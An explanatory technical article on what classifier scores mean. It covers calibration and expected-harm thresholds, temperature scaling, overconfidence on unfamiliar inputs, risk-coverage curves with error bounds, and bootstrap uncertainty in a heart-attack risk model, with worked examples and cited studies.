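# Classifier confidence and the risk of acting on a prediction

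## What a classifier's score says and what risk means

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, called labels: e-mails into spam and not spam, chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, card payments into legitimate and fraudulent. Engineers usually build classifiers with machine learning. They collect many inputs with known correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. The resulting program, called a model, can then label new inputs.

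Most classifiers attach a number to each answer. A high number sometimes means that the answer is safe to act on, and people often read it that way, but a label that is very probably right can still be a bad one to act on. People take the number for at least four different things: the probability of some outcome, the model's confidence in its label, the quality of the evidence behind the probability, and the harm to expect from acting on the answer.

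### From a score to an action

A classifier's *score* is the number it attaches to an answer. A typical neural network computes one score per label, then rescales the scores so that they are all positive and add up to one. The rescaled scores look like probabilities, but rescaling does not make them match how often the outcomes occur. OpenAI's moderation service screens text and images for harmful content, and its older documentation apparently said that its scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to a line quoted in a forum post titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*.

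A *threshold* is the score at which the action changes. With two labels, the usual default is to pick the more likely one, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning algorithms do this implicitly, because their designers aim for as many correct labels as possible. An operator can choose a different threshold. One developer, in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, reported that OpenAI's service had flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. The operator also chooses what to do after a flag. OpenAI suggests filtering the content, routing the request to review, or intervening against the account. These actions affect the user very differently, though each may be based on a single score.

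Many systems can also *abstain*, which means they decline to act on a prediction and pass the case to a person or a further test. A system's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it acts on its prediction.

### Outcome probability and confidence

The *outcome probability* is the model's estimate of how likely the outcome is, for example a 2% chance that a patient has a disease. *Confidence* is the probability the model gives to the label it chose. With two labels, if the outcome probability is p, the confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. The patient with a 2% chance of disease therefore gets the label "healthy" with 98% confidence. Both figures carry the same information, but *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) advises scientists to consider giving such figures both ways, because readers take a 10% chance of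 dying as worse news than a 90% chance of surviving.

Researchers also confuse confidence in an answer with the probability of "yes". In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) had language models answer yes-or-no questions and state their confidence in each answer. A "no" at 0.95 means a 5% probability of "yes", and a "yes" at 0.55 means 55%, but ranking cases by stated confidence puts the "no" higher. Sun, Sun and Geng argue that language models' reputation for unreliable confidence comes partly from evaluations that didn't convert stated confidence into the probability of "yes".

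A confidence score doesn't show whether the classifier answered "yes" or "no". Sun and colleagues study systems that accept every answer above a confidence threshold, whether it is "yes" or "no", and send the rest to a human reviewer. An operator of such a system typically sets a maximum error rate, say 5% of accepted answers, and tries to accept as many answers as possible without exceeding it. That is sensible where a wrong "no" and a wrong "yes" do about equal damage, which is not the case in a cancer screening programme.

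The *error rate* is the share of predictions that are wrong. A *confident error* is a wrong prediction made with high confidence. It adds as much to the error rate as a low-confidence error, regardless of the consequences.

### Risk as expected harm

The word "risk" has several meanings, which cause confusion between fields. In machine learning it often means the error rate, as in the paper by Sun and colleagues. In medicine it usually means a probability. A doctor who puts a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack at 8% is stating how likely the heart attack is, not how bad it would be. Law and risk management tend to include the severity of the harm. The EU AI Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the probability of harm with its severity.

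The last sense of *risk* is the useful one for someone deciding whether to act. In this sense, risk is the expected harm of acting on a prediction, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its harm.

Suppose a classifier screens parcels for dangerous contents. Staff can clear a parcel at once or have an inspector open it. Opening it costs c, whatever is inside. Clearing it costs nothing if the parcel is harmless and H if it is dangerous, so with a probability p of danger the expected harm of clearing is p × H. Assume for now that the inspector catches everything. Checking is then the cheaper choice whenever p × H is greater than c, which is to say whenever

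p > c/H.

Let a check cost 5, and take two parcels that the classifier has labelled harmless.

| | Confidence in "harmless" | p | H | Expected harm if cleared | Threshold c/H | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel A | 98% | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 0.5% | Check |
| Parcel B | 60% | 40% | 10 | 4 | 50% | Clear |

Acting on the label for parcel A is five times as risky as acting on the label for parcel B, even though the model is more confident about A. Parcel B is twenty times as likely to be dangerous, but a mistake there would do so little harm that a check isn't justified. Leaving parcel A unopened would be justified only if the model's confidence reached 99.5%.

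If inspectors find only a share r of the dangerous parcels they check, a check prevents an expected harm of r × p × H instead of p × H, and the threshold becomes c/(rH). For parcel A and an inspector who finds 80%, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.625%. A less reliable check is therefore worth making less often, even though the harm it fails to prevent remains.

Elkan's general principle is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less probable label were true. The paper's main illustration is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment of x dollars. Elkan puts the cost of refusing an honest customer at $20 and the benefit of refusing a fraudster at $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses all x dollars, and approving an honest one earns 2% of x. If a $100 payment is 95% likely to be honest, approving it loses $3.10 on average and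 refusing it loses $18, so the bank should approve. If a $1,000 payment is equally likely to be honest, approving it loses $31 on average and refusing it still loses $18, so the bank should refuse even though the customer is very probably honest.

To apply a small threshold, such as 0.5%, an operator also needs scores that distinguish 0.3% from 2%. Sun and colleagues tested nine language models on three benchmarks and found that a model's stated confidence took between one and thirteen distinct values across a whole test set. GPT-4o-mini used just two on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Even if such a score ranks the cases well, it may be too coarse to apply a threshold based on the consequences of errors.

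The classifier doesn't output H either. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use the company's Gemini language models, explains that the content filter blocks text according to the probability that it is unsafe, without considering severity. In its example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second sentence worse. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a version for business customers that also returns a separate severity score, which is something like H. Either score can be high while the other is low. In one sample output, a response gets a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43.

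Even with both scores, the filter doesn't compute an expected harm. Its combined method blocks a text when either score reaches the chosen level, so a text with a negligible probability and a high severity gets blocked at every level. Severity on a general scale also isn't the harm in a particular use, so someone who knows the application has to supply H. Google notes, for example, that a developer writing video-game dialogue may accept more content that the filter rates as dangerous.

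### The evidence behind a probability

Everything so far treats p as known. In practice p is an estimate, and two equal estimates can rest on very unequal evidence. If 1 patient in a sample of 50 had a complication, the observed rate is 2%. If 200 in a sample of 10,000 had it, the rate is again 2%. A 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that captures the true rate in at least about 95% of repeated samples, runs from about 0.05% to 10.6% in the small sample and from 1.7% to 2.3% in the large one. (This "confidence" is a statistician's term and has nothing to do with a classifier's confidence in its label.)

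*Uncertainty about the probability* is how far the estimate could move with other or better data. It matters most when the threshold lies inside the range of plausible estimates. With H at 1,000, the small sample is compatible with an expected harm anywhere from 0.5 to 106, so a check that costs 5 might or might not be worth doing. The large sample puts the expected harm between 17 and 23, so the check is worth doing anywhere in that range.

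The classic example comes from a philosophy essay, *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1988; first published in 1982), in which Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in the first match, including their past results and present form, and concludes that they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. She has heard that one player in the third is excellent and the other is an amateur, so everyone considers the result settled, but she doesn't know which is which.

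If Miss Julie has to name a probability that a given player wins, she will say one half for each match. One more fact would move her estimate for the third match almost to 0 or 1, while hardly anything short of playing the first match would change her estimate for that one. The strict Bayesian view holds that a single set of probabilities represents all that a person knows and that the right choice is the one with the highest expected value, which makes the three bets equivalent. Gärdenfors and Sahlin criticise this view and find it reasonable to take the first bet and refuse the others. Whether a decision should depend on more than the average probability remains in dispute.

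The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, addresses this problem with two scales. *Likelihood* expresses probability in words: "very likely" means 90 to 100%, "likely" 66 to 100%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, down to "exceptionally unlikely" at 0 to 1%. *Confidence* describes how well founded a finding is, on five levels from very low to very high. Author teams judge it from the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and from the degree of agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues write that it "should not be interpreted probabilistically", whereas machine-learning engineers use "confidence" for the score a classifier gives its prediction.

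Most findings are stated on only one of the scales. The guidance reserves likelihood for findings in which confidence is high or very high, and authors then need not state the confidence. So when an IPCC report calls a finding "likely" without stating a confidence level, it implies that confidence is at least high. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Under that rule, Miss Julie could use the phrase for her first match, but for the second she would have to describe her evidence.

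*Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, notes that the panel had left this convention unchanged since 2010, although critics found that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. Classifier scores usually come with no such convention, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether a 2% rests on fifty cases or ten thousand.

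### Calibration

The rule p > c/H depends on an accurate p. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, an operator can set the threshold directly at c/H if the model is calibrated and the dataset is representative and large enough.

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all the cases to which it gave a probability of 80%, the outcome occurred in about 80%. Engineers can measure the mismatch on cases with known outcomes and can often reduce it by rescaling the scores. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and long-established type, tend to put cases in the right order but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

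Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so a single prediction cannot have it. A patient given an 80% chance of disease either has it or does not, and neither result shows that 80% was wrong. One case can refute only a stated 0% or 100%. Calibration also depends on which group one picks. If a model gives 80% to a thousand patients and 800 of them turn out to be ill, it is perfectly calibrated for that group. But if 500 of the patients came from one clinic, where 450 were ill, and 500 from another, where 350 were, then 80% was too low for the first clinic and too high for the second. A calibrated model can also be useless. If 2% of people have a disease, a program that assigns 2% to everyone is calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another.

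Calibration also depends on the population. The *base rate* is how common the outcome is among the cases to which people apply the classifier, and Elkan derives how a probability should change when the base rate does. Suppose a model is calibrated on data in which half the cases are positive, and it gives one input a 90% probability of being positive, or odds of 9:1. In a population in which 1% of cases are positive, the odds before seeing the input fall from 1:1 to 1:99. The odds for this input fall in the same proportion, to 9:99, which is a probability of 8.3%. Unless someone adjusts the model, it will still return 90%.

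That correction works only if new positive and negative cases resemble the old cases in the same class. An *unfamiliar input*, one unlike those in the training data, breaks this assumption. The model still returns a score for it, but engineers can't tell from the frequencies they checked on familiar cases whether that score is reliable.

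## Image classifiers that are confident and wrong

Much of what researchers know about classifier confidence comes from image recognition, where large public sets of labelled pictures make mistakes easy to count. The rule p > c/H is least reliable when a classifier is confident but wrong. An operator who reads 99% confidence as a 1% chance of error will underestimate the expected harm tenfold if the true chance is 10%.

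### Softmax and temperature

A network that chooses among K labels ends in K raw outputs, which can be any numbers, positive or negative. The function that rescales them is the *softmax*. It gives label k the probability

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)),

where z_1 to z_K are the raw outputs and T is a positive number, the *temperature*. Engineers normally train with T at 1.

Suppose the labels are cat, dog and fox, and a picture produces raw outputs of 5, 2 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1, so "cat" gets 148.4 out of 156.8, or 0.95. At T = 2, the outputs shrink to 2.5, 1 and 0 before the exponential, and "cat" gets 0.77. At T = 0.5, it gets 0.997. The ranking of the labels stays the same, but the confidence in "cat" changes with the temperature, a setting that has nothing to do with the picture. A very high temperature brings all three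 labels close to one third, and a temperature near zero gives the top label a probability close to 1.

Only the differences between the raw outputs matter, so outputs of −5, −8 and −10 also give "cat" 0.95 at T = 1. High confidence means one label's raw output is well above the others, which can happen even for a picture that shows no animal.

### Why training inflates confidence

The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error*. An engineer runs the network on N labelled pictures that played no part in training, sorts the predictions by confidence into bins (often fifteen), and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels there. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin:

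calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 68%, the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 percentage points.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this measure to show that the networks of the time were much more overconfident than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had a calibration error of 4.9 points. A 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5 points, although it labeled more images correctly.

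Their explanation is based on the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. For each training picture, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.99 gives 0.010 and 0.999 gives 0.001. Once a large network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, its accuracy on them can barely improve, but the loss can still fall if the confidence rises. So the algorithm keeps increasing the differences between the raw outputs. Confidence also rises on new pictures, including those the network labels wrongly. If the correct label's probability on such a picture falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9.

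Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a variant of the 110-layer network. Late in training, its error on the test pictures still fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on them rose. Someone who looked only at the error rate would have missed that the network's probabilities had become worse.

Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks with less weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's internal numbers small. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors cause overconfidence. Size probably isn't the only factor. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites mathematical results on simpler models in which calibration does not steadily worsen as parameters are added.

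### Temperature scaling

To correct a network's confidence, Guo and colleagues recommend leaving the trained network as it is and choosing the T that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled pictures held out from training. For an overconfident network, the best T is above 1. The search takes a fraction of a second, and it cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. A more flexible method, which adjusts about 10,000 numbers instead of one, raised the error to 25.5 points because it fit the held-out pictures too closely.

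Temperature scaling doesn't change how a classifier ranks the labels, so every wrong prediction stays wrong. It adjusts confidence to match accuracy on average. After scaling, about 20% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be wrong, but scaling doesn't help identify which ones.

The fit can also go badly wrong on a small held-out set. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the network makes no mistakes on that set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the procedure drives all confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen by luck, since a network that is right 98% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of classifying 50 pictures without an error. One remedy they suggest is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can only lower the confidence. That would be safe if networks were always overconfident before scaling, but some are not.

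Several recent studies instead found classifiers that were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories of photographs, and found that the three newer designs were systematically underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of the pictures correctly with a calibration error of 9.4 points. An older design, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a calibration error of 3.8 points. Scaling reduced the error to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 for the Vision Transformer. Hekler and colleagues did not establish whether the underconfidence comes from the networks' design, the huge datasets used to prepare them or the training techniques.

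Medical classifiers can also be underconfident. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports two networks for brain-tumour scans whose best temperature averaged 0.62. Scaling cut their calibration errors from about 7 points to about 2. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of cervical-cell images, two of three networks ended at a temperature of about 0.25, the lowest value the search allowed, so the best value may be lower. Other networks are still overconfident. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), Gogulapati trained an ordinary 18-layer network from scratch, and its confidence averaged 98.1% on 1,000 pictures, of which it labelled 92.4% correctly.

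An engineer therefore can't tell from a model's release year whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and has to measure this on pictures from the intended use. Underconfidence mostly leads to unnecessary checks, so it is the milder fault where missing a danger is far worse than making an extra check.

Good calibration may not last when the pictures change. Hekler and colleagues also degraded the ImageNet pictures with blur, snow, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell faster than confidence did. This at first improved calibration in the newer networks, because they had been underconfident. Temperature scaling on clean pictures removes that underconfidence. For EVA, another of the newer networks, calibration error was 1.8 points higher with scaling than without it at the fourth level of corruption, and 3.4 points higher at the fifth. Older networks still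 gained from scaling on two other sets of shifted photographs, though less on the harder one.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in a large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves farther from the training data. Such inputs resemble nothing in the training set, unlike a blurred photograph of a dog, which still resembles the training pictures to some extent.

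These networks consist of units that apply a function called ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and returns zero otherwise. For a given input, each unit is either on (its output is positive) or off (its output is zero). As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each raw output is a linear function of the input. When a unit switches on or off, a different linear function applies. Because a network has finitely many units, it has finitely many on-off patterns. These patterns divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and the raw outputs are linear within each one.

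Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. For a picture, this means multiplying every pixel value by α. The input travels outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, a straight line that has left one of them cannot enter it again, and because there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the raw output for label k has the form

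z_k = α × s_k + a_k,

where the slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The label with the largest slope pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Since the softmax depends only on leads, the confidence tends to 1. The argument fails only if labels tie for the largest slope, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

Rescaling can't fix this. Suppose there are two labels and the lead is 0.2α. The confidence is 88% at α = 10, where the lead is 2, and 99.995% at α = 50, where the lead is 10. A temperature of 10 divides every lead by ten, so the network reaches 88% at α = 100 and 99.995% at α = 500. Raising the temperature only increases the α at which the network reaches a given confidence by a fixed factor. Abstaining at low confidence does not help either, because the network gives these inputs some of its highest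 confidences.

Not all classifiers are confident on inputs far from every training example. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose outputs shrink with distance from the training examples, gives all labels nearly equal probability on such inputs.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so α cannot grow without limit. They still tested the construction on image classifiers by multiplying random noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the noise typically had to be multiplied by 8.1 before the network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the factor was 1.5. When they forced the enlarged noise back into the permitted range of pixel values, at least 98% of the resulting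 images still got more than 95% confidence. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the theorem is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it is about ReLU networks and many recent image models use smoother functions.

Some inputs, such as time, have no natural maximum. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) use a brain scan, the date and a person's earlier results to predict whether the person will be cognitively normal, mildly impaired or ill with Alzheimer's disease. They trained their models on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested them on data from 2016 to 2025, so the date alone put the test inputs well outside the training range. They prove that ordinary ReLU classifiers become overconfident in this situation.

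Hoffmann and Klein replace the one fixed set of weights in the network's last layer with a distribution of plausible weights and average the resulting predictions. Far from the data, different plausible weights favour different labels. This disagreement grows with distance, as the top label's lead does, and keeps the average prediction from becoming certain. Hoffmann and Klein report considerably better long-term predictions, although the two later test sets contained only 92 and 11 observations.

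### A test on unfamiliar pictures

Networks can be confident about unfamiliar pictures even without such extreme distances. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on pictures of other things. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so the lowest possible confidence is 10%, which would be sensible for a picture that fits none of them. The table gives the average confidence on these pictures after ordinary training and after a special training method.

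| Pictures | Ordinary training | Special training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: CIFAR-10 test pictures | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unfamiliar: photographs from CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 64.8% |
| Unfamiliar: house numbers | 84.2% | 13.2% |
| Unfamiliar: noise | 85.6% | 16.2% |

A network given ordinary training labelled house numbers as animals or vehicles with an average confidence of 84%. Tang and colleagues' method blends features of different training pictures to create ambiguous ones, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the labels when it sees them. The method works very well on house numbers but much less well on photographs of other everyday things, which look more like the training set. In this test the error rate on familiar pictures rose from 5.8% to 7.5%, although Tang and colleagues write that their method does not sacrifice accuracy on such pictures.

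Overconfidence on unfamiliar pictures also varies a lot between networks. In the same experiments, a network trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 11% on noise, close to the minimum possible.

Although 84% is lower than 98%, a confidence threshold does a poor job of separating the house numbers from the familiar pictures. Hein and colleagues ran a similar comparison and set the threshold so that 95% of the familiar pictures passed. With ordinary training, 78% of the house numbers also passed.

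### What calibration error hides

A 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy adds the same amount to calibration error at any confidence level. A classifier that is 55% confident but right only 50% of the time makes about a ninth more errors than its confidence implies (50% instead of 45%). One that is 95% confident but right only 90% of the time makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies (10% instead of 5%).

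A small calibration error can mean a large underestimate of risk, especially when confidence is close to 100%. Suppose a network makes 10,000 predictions, all at 99.99% confidence, and ten are wrong. Its accuracy is 99.9%, so its calibration error is only 0.09 percentage points, which would look excellent in a published comparison. But 99.99% confidence implies one error in 10,000 predictions, so the network makes ten times as many mistakes as it should.

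Understating the chance of error by a factor of ten can change whether a prediction should be checked. If the burden of a check (c) is 5 and the harm from an error (H) is 20,000, a check is worth making when the chance of error is above c/H, or 0.025%. The stated chance is 0.01%, which gives an expected harm of 2 and implies that the check isn't worth making. But the true chance is 0.1%, so the expected harm is 20 and the check is well worth making.

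Averaging within bins hides other faults. For example, half the predictions in a bin might have 82% confidence and be right 88% of the time, while the other half have 88% confidence and are right 82% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error, although both stated probabilities are wrong. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research showing that binning tends to underestimate the error, and reports a second measure for that reason.

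Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose a measure that responds to excess errors at high confidence. Their *calibrated size ratio* adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong predictions only, and divides the sum by the number of all predictions:

calibrated size ratio = (1/N) × Σ over errors of 1/(1 − confidence).

An error at 50% confidence adds 2 to the sum, an error at 99% adds 100, and an error at 99.99% adds 10,000. In a calibrated model, high-confidence errors are rare enough to offset their weight, and the ratio is about 1. In the example, ten errors add 100,000, and dividing by the 10,000 predictions gives a ratio of 10. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret this to mean that a calibrated model would need a dataset ten times as large to produce those errors at those levels of confidence.

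They also prove that a low calibration error does not rule out this kind of failure. For any dataset with at least one wrong prediction, confidences can be assigned that keep the calibration error below 1/N and raise the ratio above any chosen number. One wrong prediction can raise the ratio this much if its confidence is close enough to 100%.

Because a single error can change this measure so much, interpreting it requires an allowance for chance. If the network in the example had made two errors, the ratio would have been 2, but a calibrated network would make two or more about a quarter of the time. It would make ten or more roughly once in nine million times. Martin-Maroto and colleagues give a formula for the ratio's normal variation, so users can judge whether chance could explain a suspicious value. The formula works less well for small samples. In trials with 100 predictions each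 from perfectly calibrated artificial data, 0.7% produced large false alarms, compared with the 0.13% expected in theory.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained a common type of classifier on fifteen datasets and adjusted its scores in two ways meant to improve calibration. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with a rising staircase of observed frequencies. It increased the number of datasets with ratios more than three standard deviations above 1 from two to ten. If the top step of the staircase contains no errors in the held-out data, the method assigns it a probability of exactly 1, and any later error there has a very large effect on the ratio. After Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling that fits a smooth curve with two parameters, no dataset had a ratio that high.

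The ratio is still an average, so too few errors at one level of confidence can cancel out too many at another. It has no finite value if a wrong prediction has exactly 100% confidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues warn that a good result applies to data like those in the test and can mislead once the data change.

### Sorting predictions by confidence

An operator who only needs to decide which predictions to trust can often do without accurate probabilities, as long as errors tend to have lower confidence than correct answers, which they do on familiar pictures. Gogulapati's network, which had 98.1% average confidence and 92.4% accuracy, made 708 errors on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. Only 8 of those errors were among the 5,000 predictions with the highest confidence.

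As the system accepts more predictions, the error rate among the accepted ones rises. Machine-learning researchers call a graph of this relationship a risk-coverage curve, where "risk" means error rate. The table shows values from the curve, starting with half the pictures accepted and ending with all of them. The last column gives the error rate among only the pictures added at each step.

| Coverage | Errors among accepted | Error rate among accepted | Error rate among those just added |
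|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 1.75% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 42.5% |

The last column matters most when choosing where to stop accepting predictions. At 90% coverage the overall error rate is 3.14%, but nearly one in five of the last thousand predictions accepted is wrong. If each error costs ten times as much as a human check, the operator should stop where the next prediction's chance of error reaches 10%, somewhere between 80% and 90% coverage. An operator who relied on the overall error rate would accept more predictions than that.

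Temperature scaling would do little to improve this curve. With two labels, it keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence, and with more labels it can change that order only somewhat. A badly calibrated network can therefore still be good at giving its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions.

Gogulapati also tested whether it helps to measure, inside the network, how far a picture lies from typical examples of its predicted label. Adding this distance to two confidence-based signals made the ranking worse, and the most trusted half then contained 34 errors. The test used one simple kind of distance and included no unfamiliar pictures, which a distance measure would be most likely to catch. All of these figures come from one network, one training run and one benchmark.

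### Putting a bound on the error rate

An operator who promises that at most 5% of accepted predictions will be wrong can't rely only on the error rate read from a curve, because that rate comes from a finite sample and the true rate may be higher. The standard remedy is to calculate an upper bound on the true rate from the number of predictions accepted in a labelled sample and the number of errors among them. The bound is the highest true error rate at which that many errors or fewer would still occur with a small chosen probability, such as 5%.

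The calculation is easiest when there are no errors. If the true error rate among accepted predictions is u, the chance of 100 correct predictions in a row is (1 − u)^100, which equals 5% when u is 2.95%. A hundred accepted predictions without a mistake therefore support the claim, at 95% statistical confidence, that the error rate is at most about 3%, but not that it is zero.

If someone tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, that result will partly reflect luck. Gogulapati therefore fixed 315 candidate rules in advance, covering several scores, thresholds and sample sizes, and divided the permitted 5% chance of failure among them, so each bound could fail with a probability of only about 0.016%. For plain confidence, the chosen rule accepted 845 of 1,000 labelled pictures and made 15 errors (1.8%). The upper bound on its error rate was 4.04%, within the 5% limit.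 With only one rule fixed in advance, the bound would have been about 2.7%. On the 10,000 test pictures, the rule accepted 8,480 predictions, and 175 of them (2.1%) were wrong.

Under the same 5% limit, the system could accept 71% of the test pictures with 250 labelled pictures, 80% with 500 and 85% with 1,000. The network was identical each time, but the operator could rely on it more often because there was more evidence about its error rate. Sample size affected the decision in the same way in the example of complication rates from 50 and 10,000 patients.

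The bound limits the error rate across the whole accepted group, but it doesn't give the chance of error for a particular picture. It also counts every error equally. Of the 708 errors, 133 were mix-ups between cats and dogs, which would do little harm in a photo album. A hospital, however, would want separate limits for missed disease and false alarms.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample and the future pictures are independent draws from the same population. A thousand consecutive frames of one video are not independent, so they hold much less information than a thousand separate pictures. A new camera, a different season or a new kind of object would change the population.

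Hein and colleagues' threshold accepts 95% of the familiar pictures and 78% of the house numbers. If house numbers came to make up a tenth of the incoming pictures, the system would accept 855 familiar pictures and 78 house numbers out of every 1,000 pictures. Every label on a house number is wrong, so these alone would produce an error rate of 8.4% among the accepted predictions. A larger labelled sample of the old pictures would have tightened the bound without revealing this problem.

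## A heart-attack risk model built from 500 or 40,830 patients

An upper bound on an error rate covers a group of predictions, but a doctor treating one patient also wants to know how well founded that patient's estimated probability is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, studied this with a model that estimates the chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. They used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs, and built the model twice with the same method. The first version used all 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, and the second used a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died, a death rate of 7% in both cases.

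Both versions are logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each of a patient's characteristics, such as age or blood pressure, by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a number L, and turns L into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−L)).

When L is 0 the probability is 50%, and when L is −3 it is 4.7%. Building the model means finding the constant and the weights that best fit the recorded deaths. Riley and colleagues considered eight characteristics and used the lasso, a method that pulls the weights towards zero so that the model fits chance patterns in the data less closely.

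For one patient, the model built from 500 patients estimated the risk of death at 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. Its confidence that this patient would survive was therefore 76%. A model built just as carefully from 500 other patients could have given 92% confidence in survival, or could have predicted death. The model built from 40,830 patients had far narrower intervals.

### How the bootstrap works

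The direct way to find out how much a prediction depends on the sample would be to collect another 500 patients, build a new model, and do this thousands of times. The *bootstrap* imitates this with the patients already in the data:

1. Draw 500 patients at random from the 500, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Build a new model from these 500 records, repeating every step of the original method, including the choice of which characteristics to keep.
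3. Use the new model to calculate the risk for the same patient as before.
4. Do this 10,000 times, sort the 10,000 risks, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining risks span the 95% interval.

The model built from 500 patients is unstable mainly because its data include so few deaths. A resample of those patients usually contains between 24 and 46 deaths, up to a third more or fewer than the original 35. A resample of the 40,830 patients usually contains between 2,750 and 2,950 deaths, within 4% of the original number. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so 82 times as many patients should make an interval about nine times narrower.

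### Right on average, unstable for one patient

The usual tests of a model can miss this instability. Fitting a logistic regression sets the constant so that the average predicted risk equals the death rate in the data. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap models therefore predicts the right total number of deaths for its own sample, but the models can assign very different risks to the same patient.

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues measured this with models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They built 100 models from samples of 400 patients and 100 from samples of 10,000, then applied all 200 to the same 100 new patients. Given one patient with cancer and one without, the models assigned the higher risk to the patient with cancer 92% of the time after training on 400 patients and 93% after training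 on 10,000. Average calibration hardly changed either. But the range containing 95% of the estimates for a given patient was, on average, 22 percentage points wide with the small samples and 4 with the large ones.

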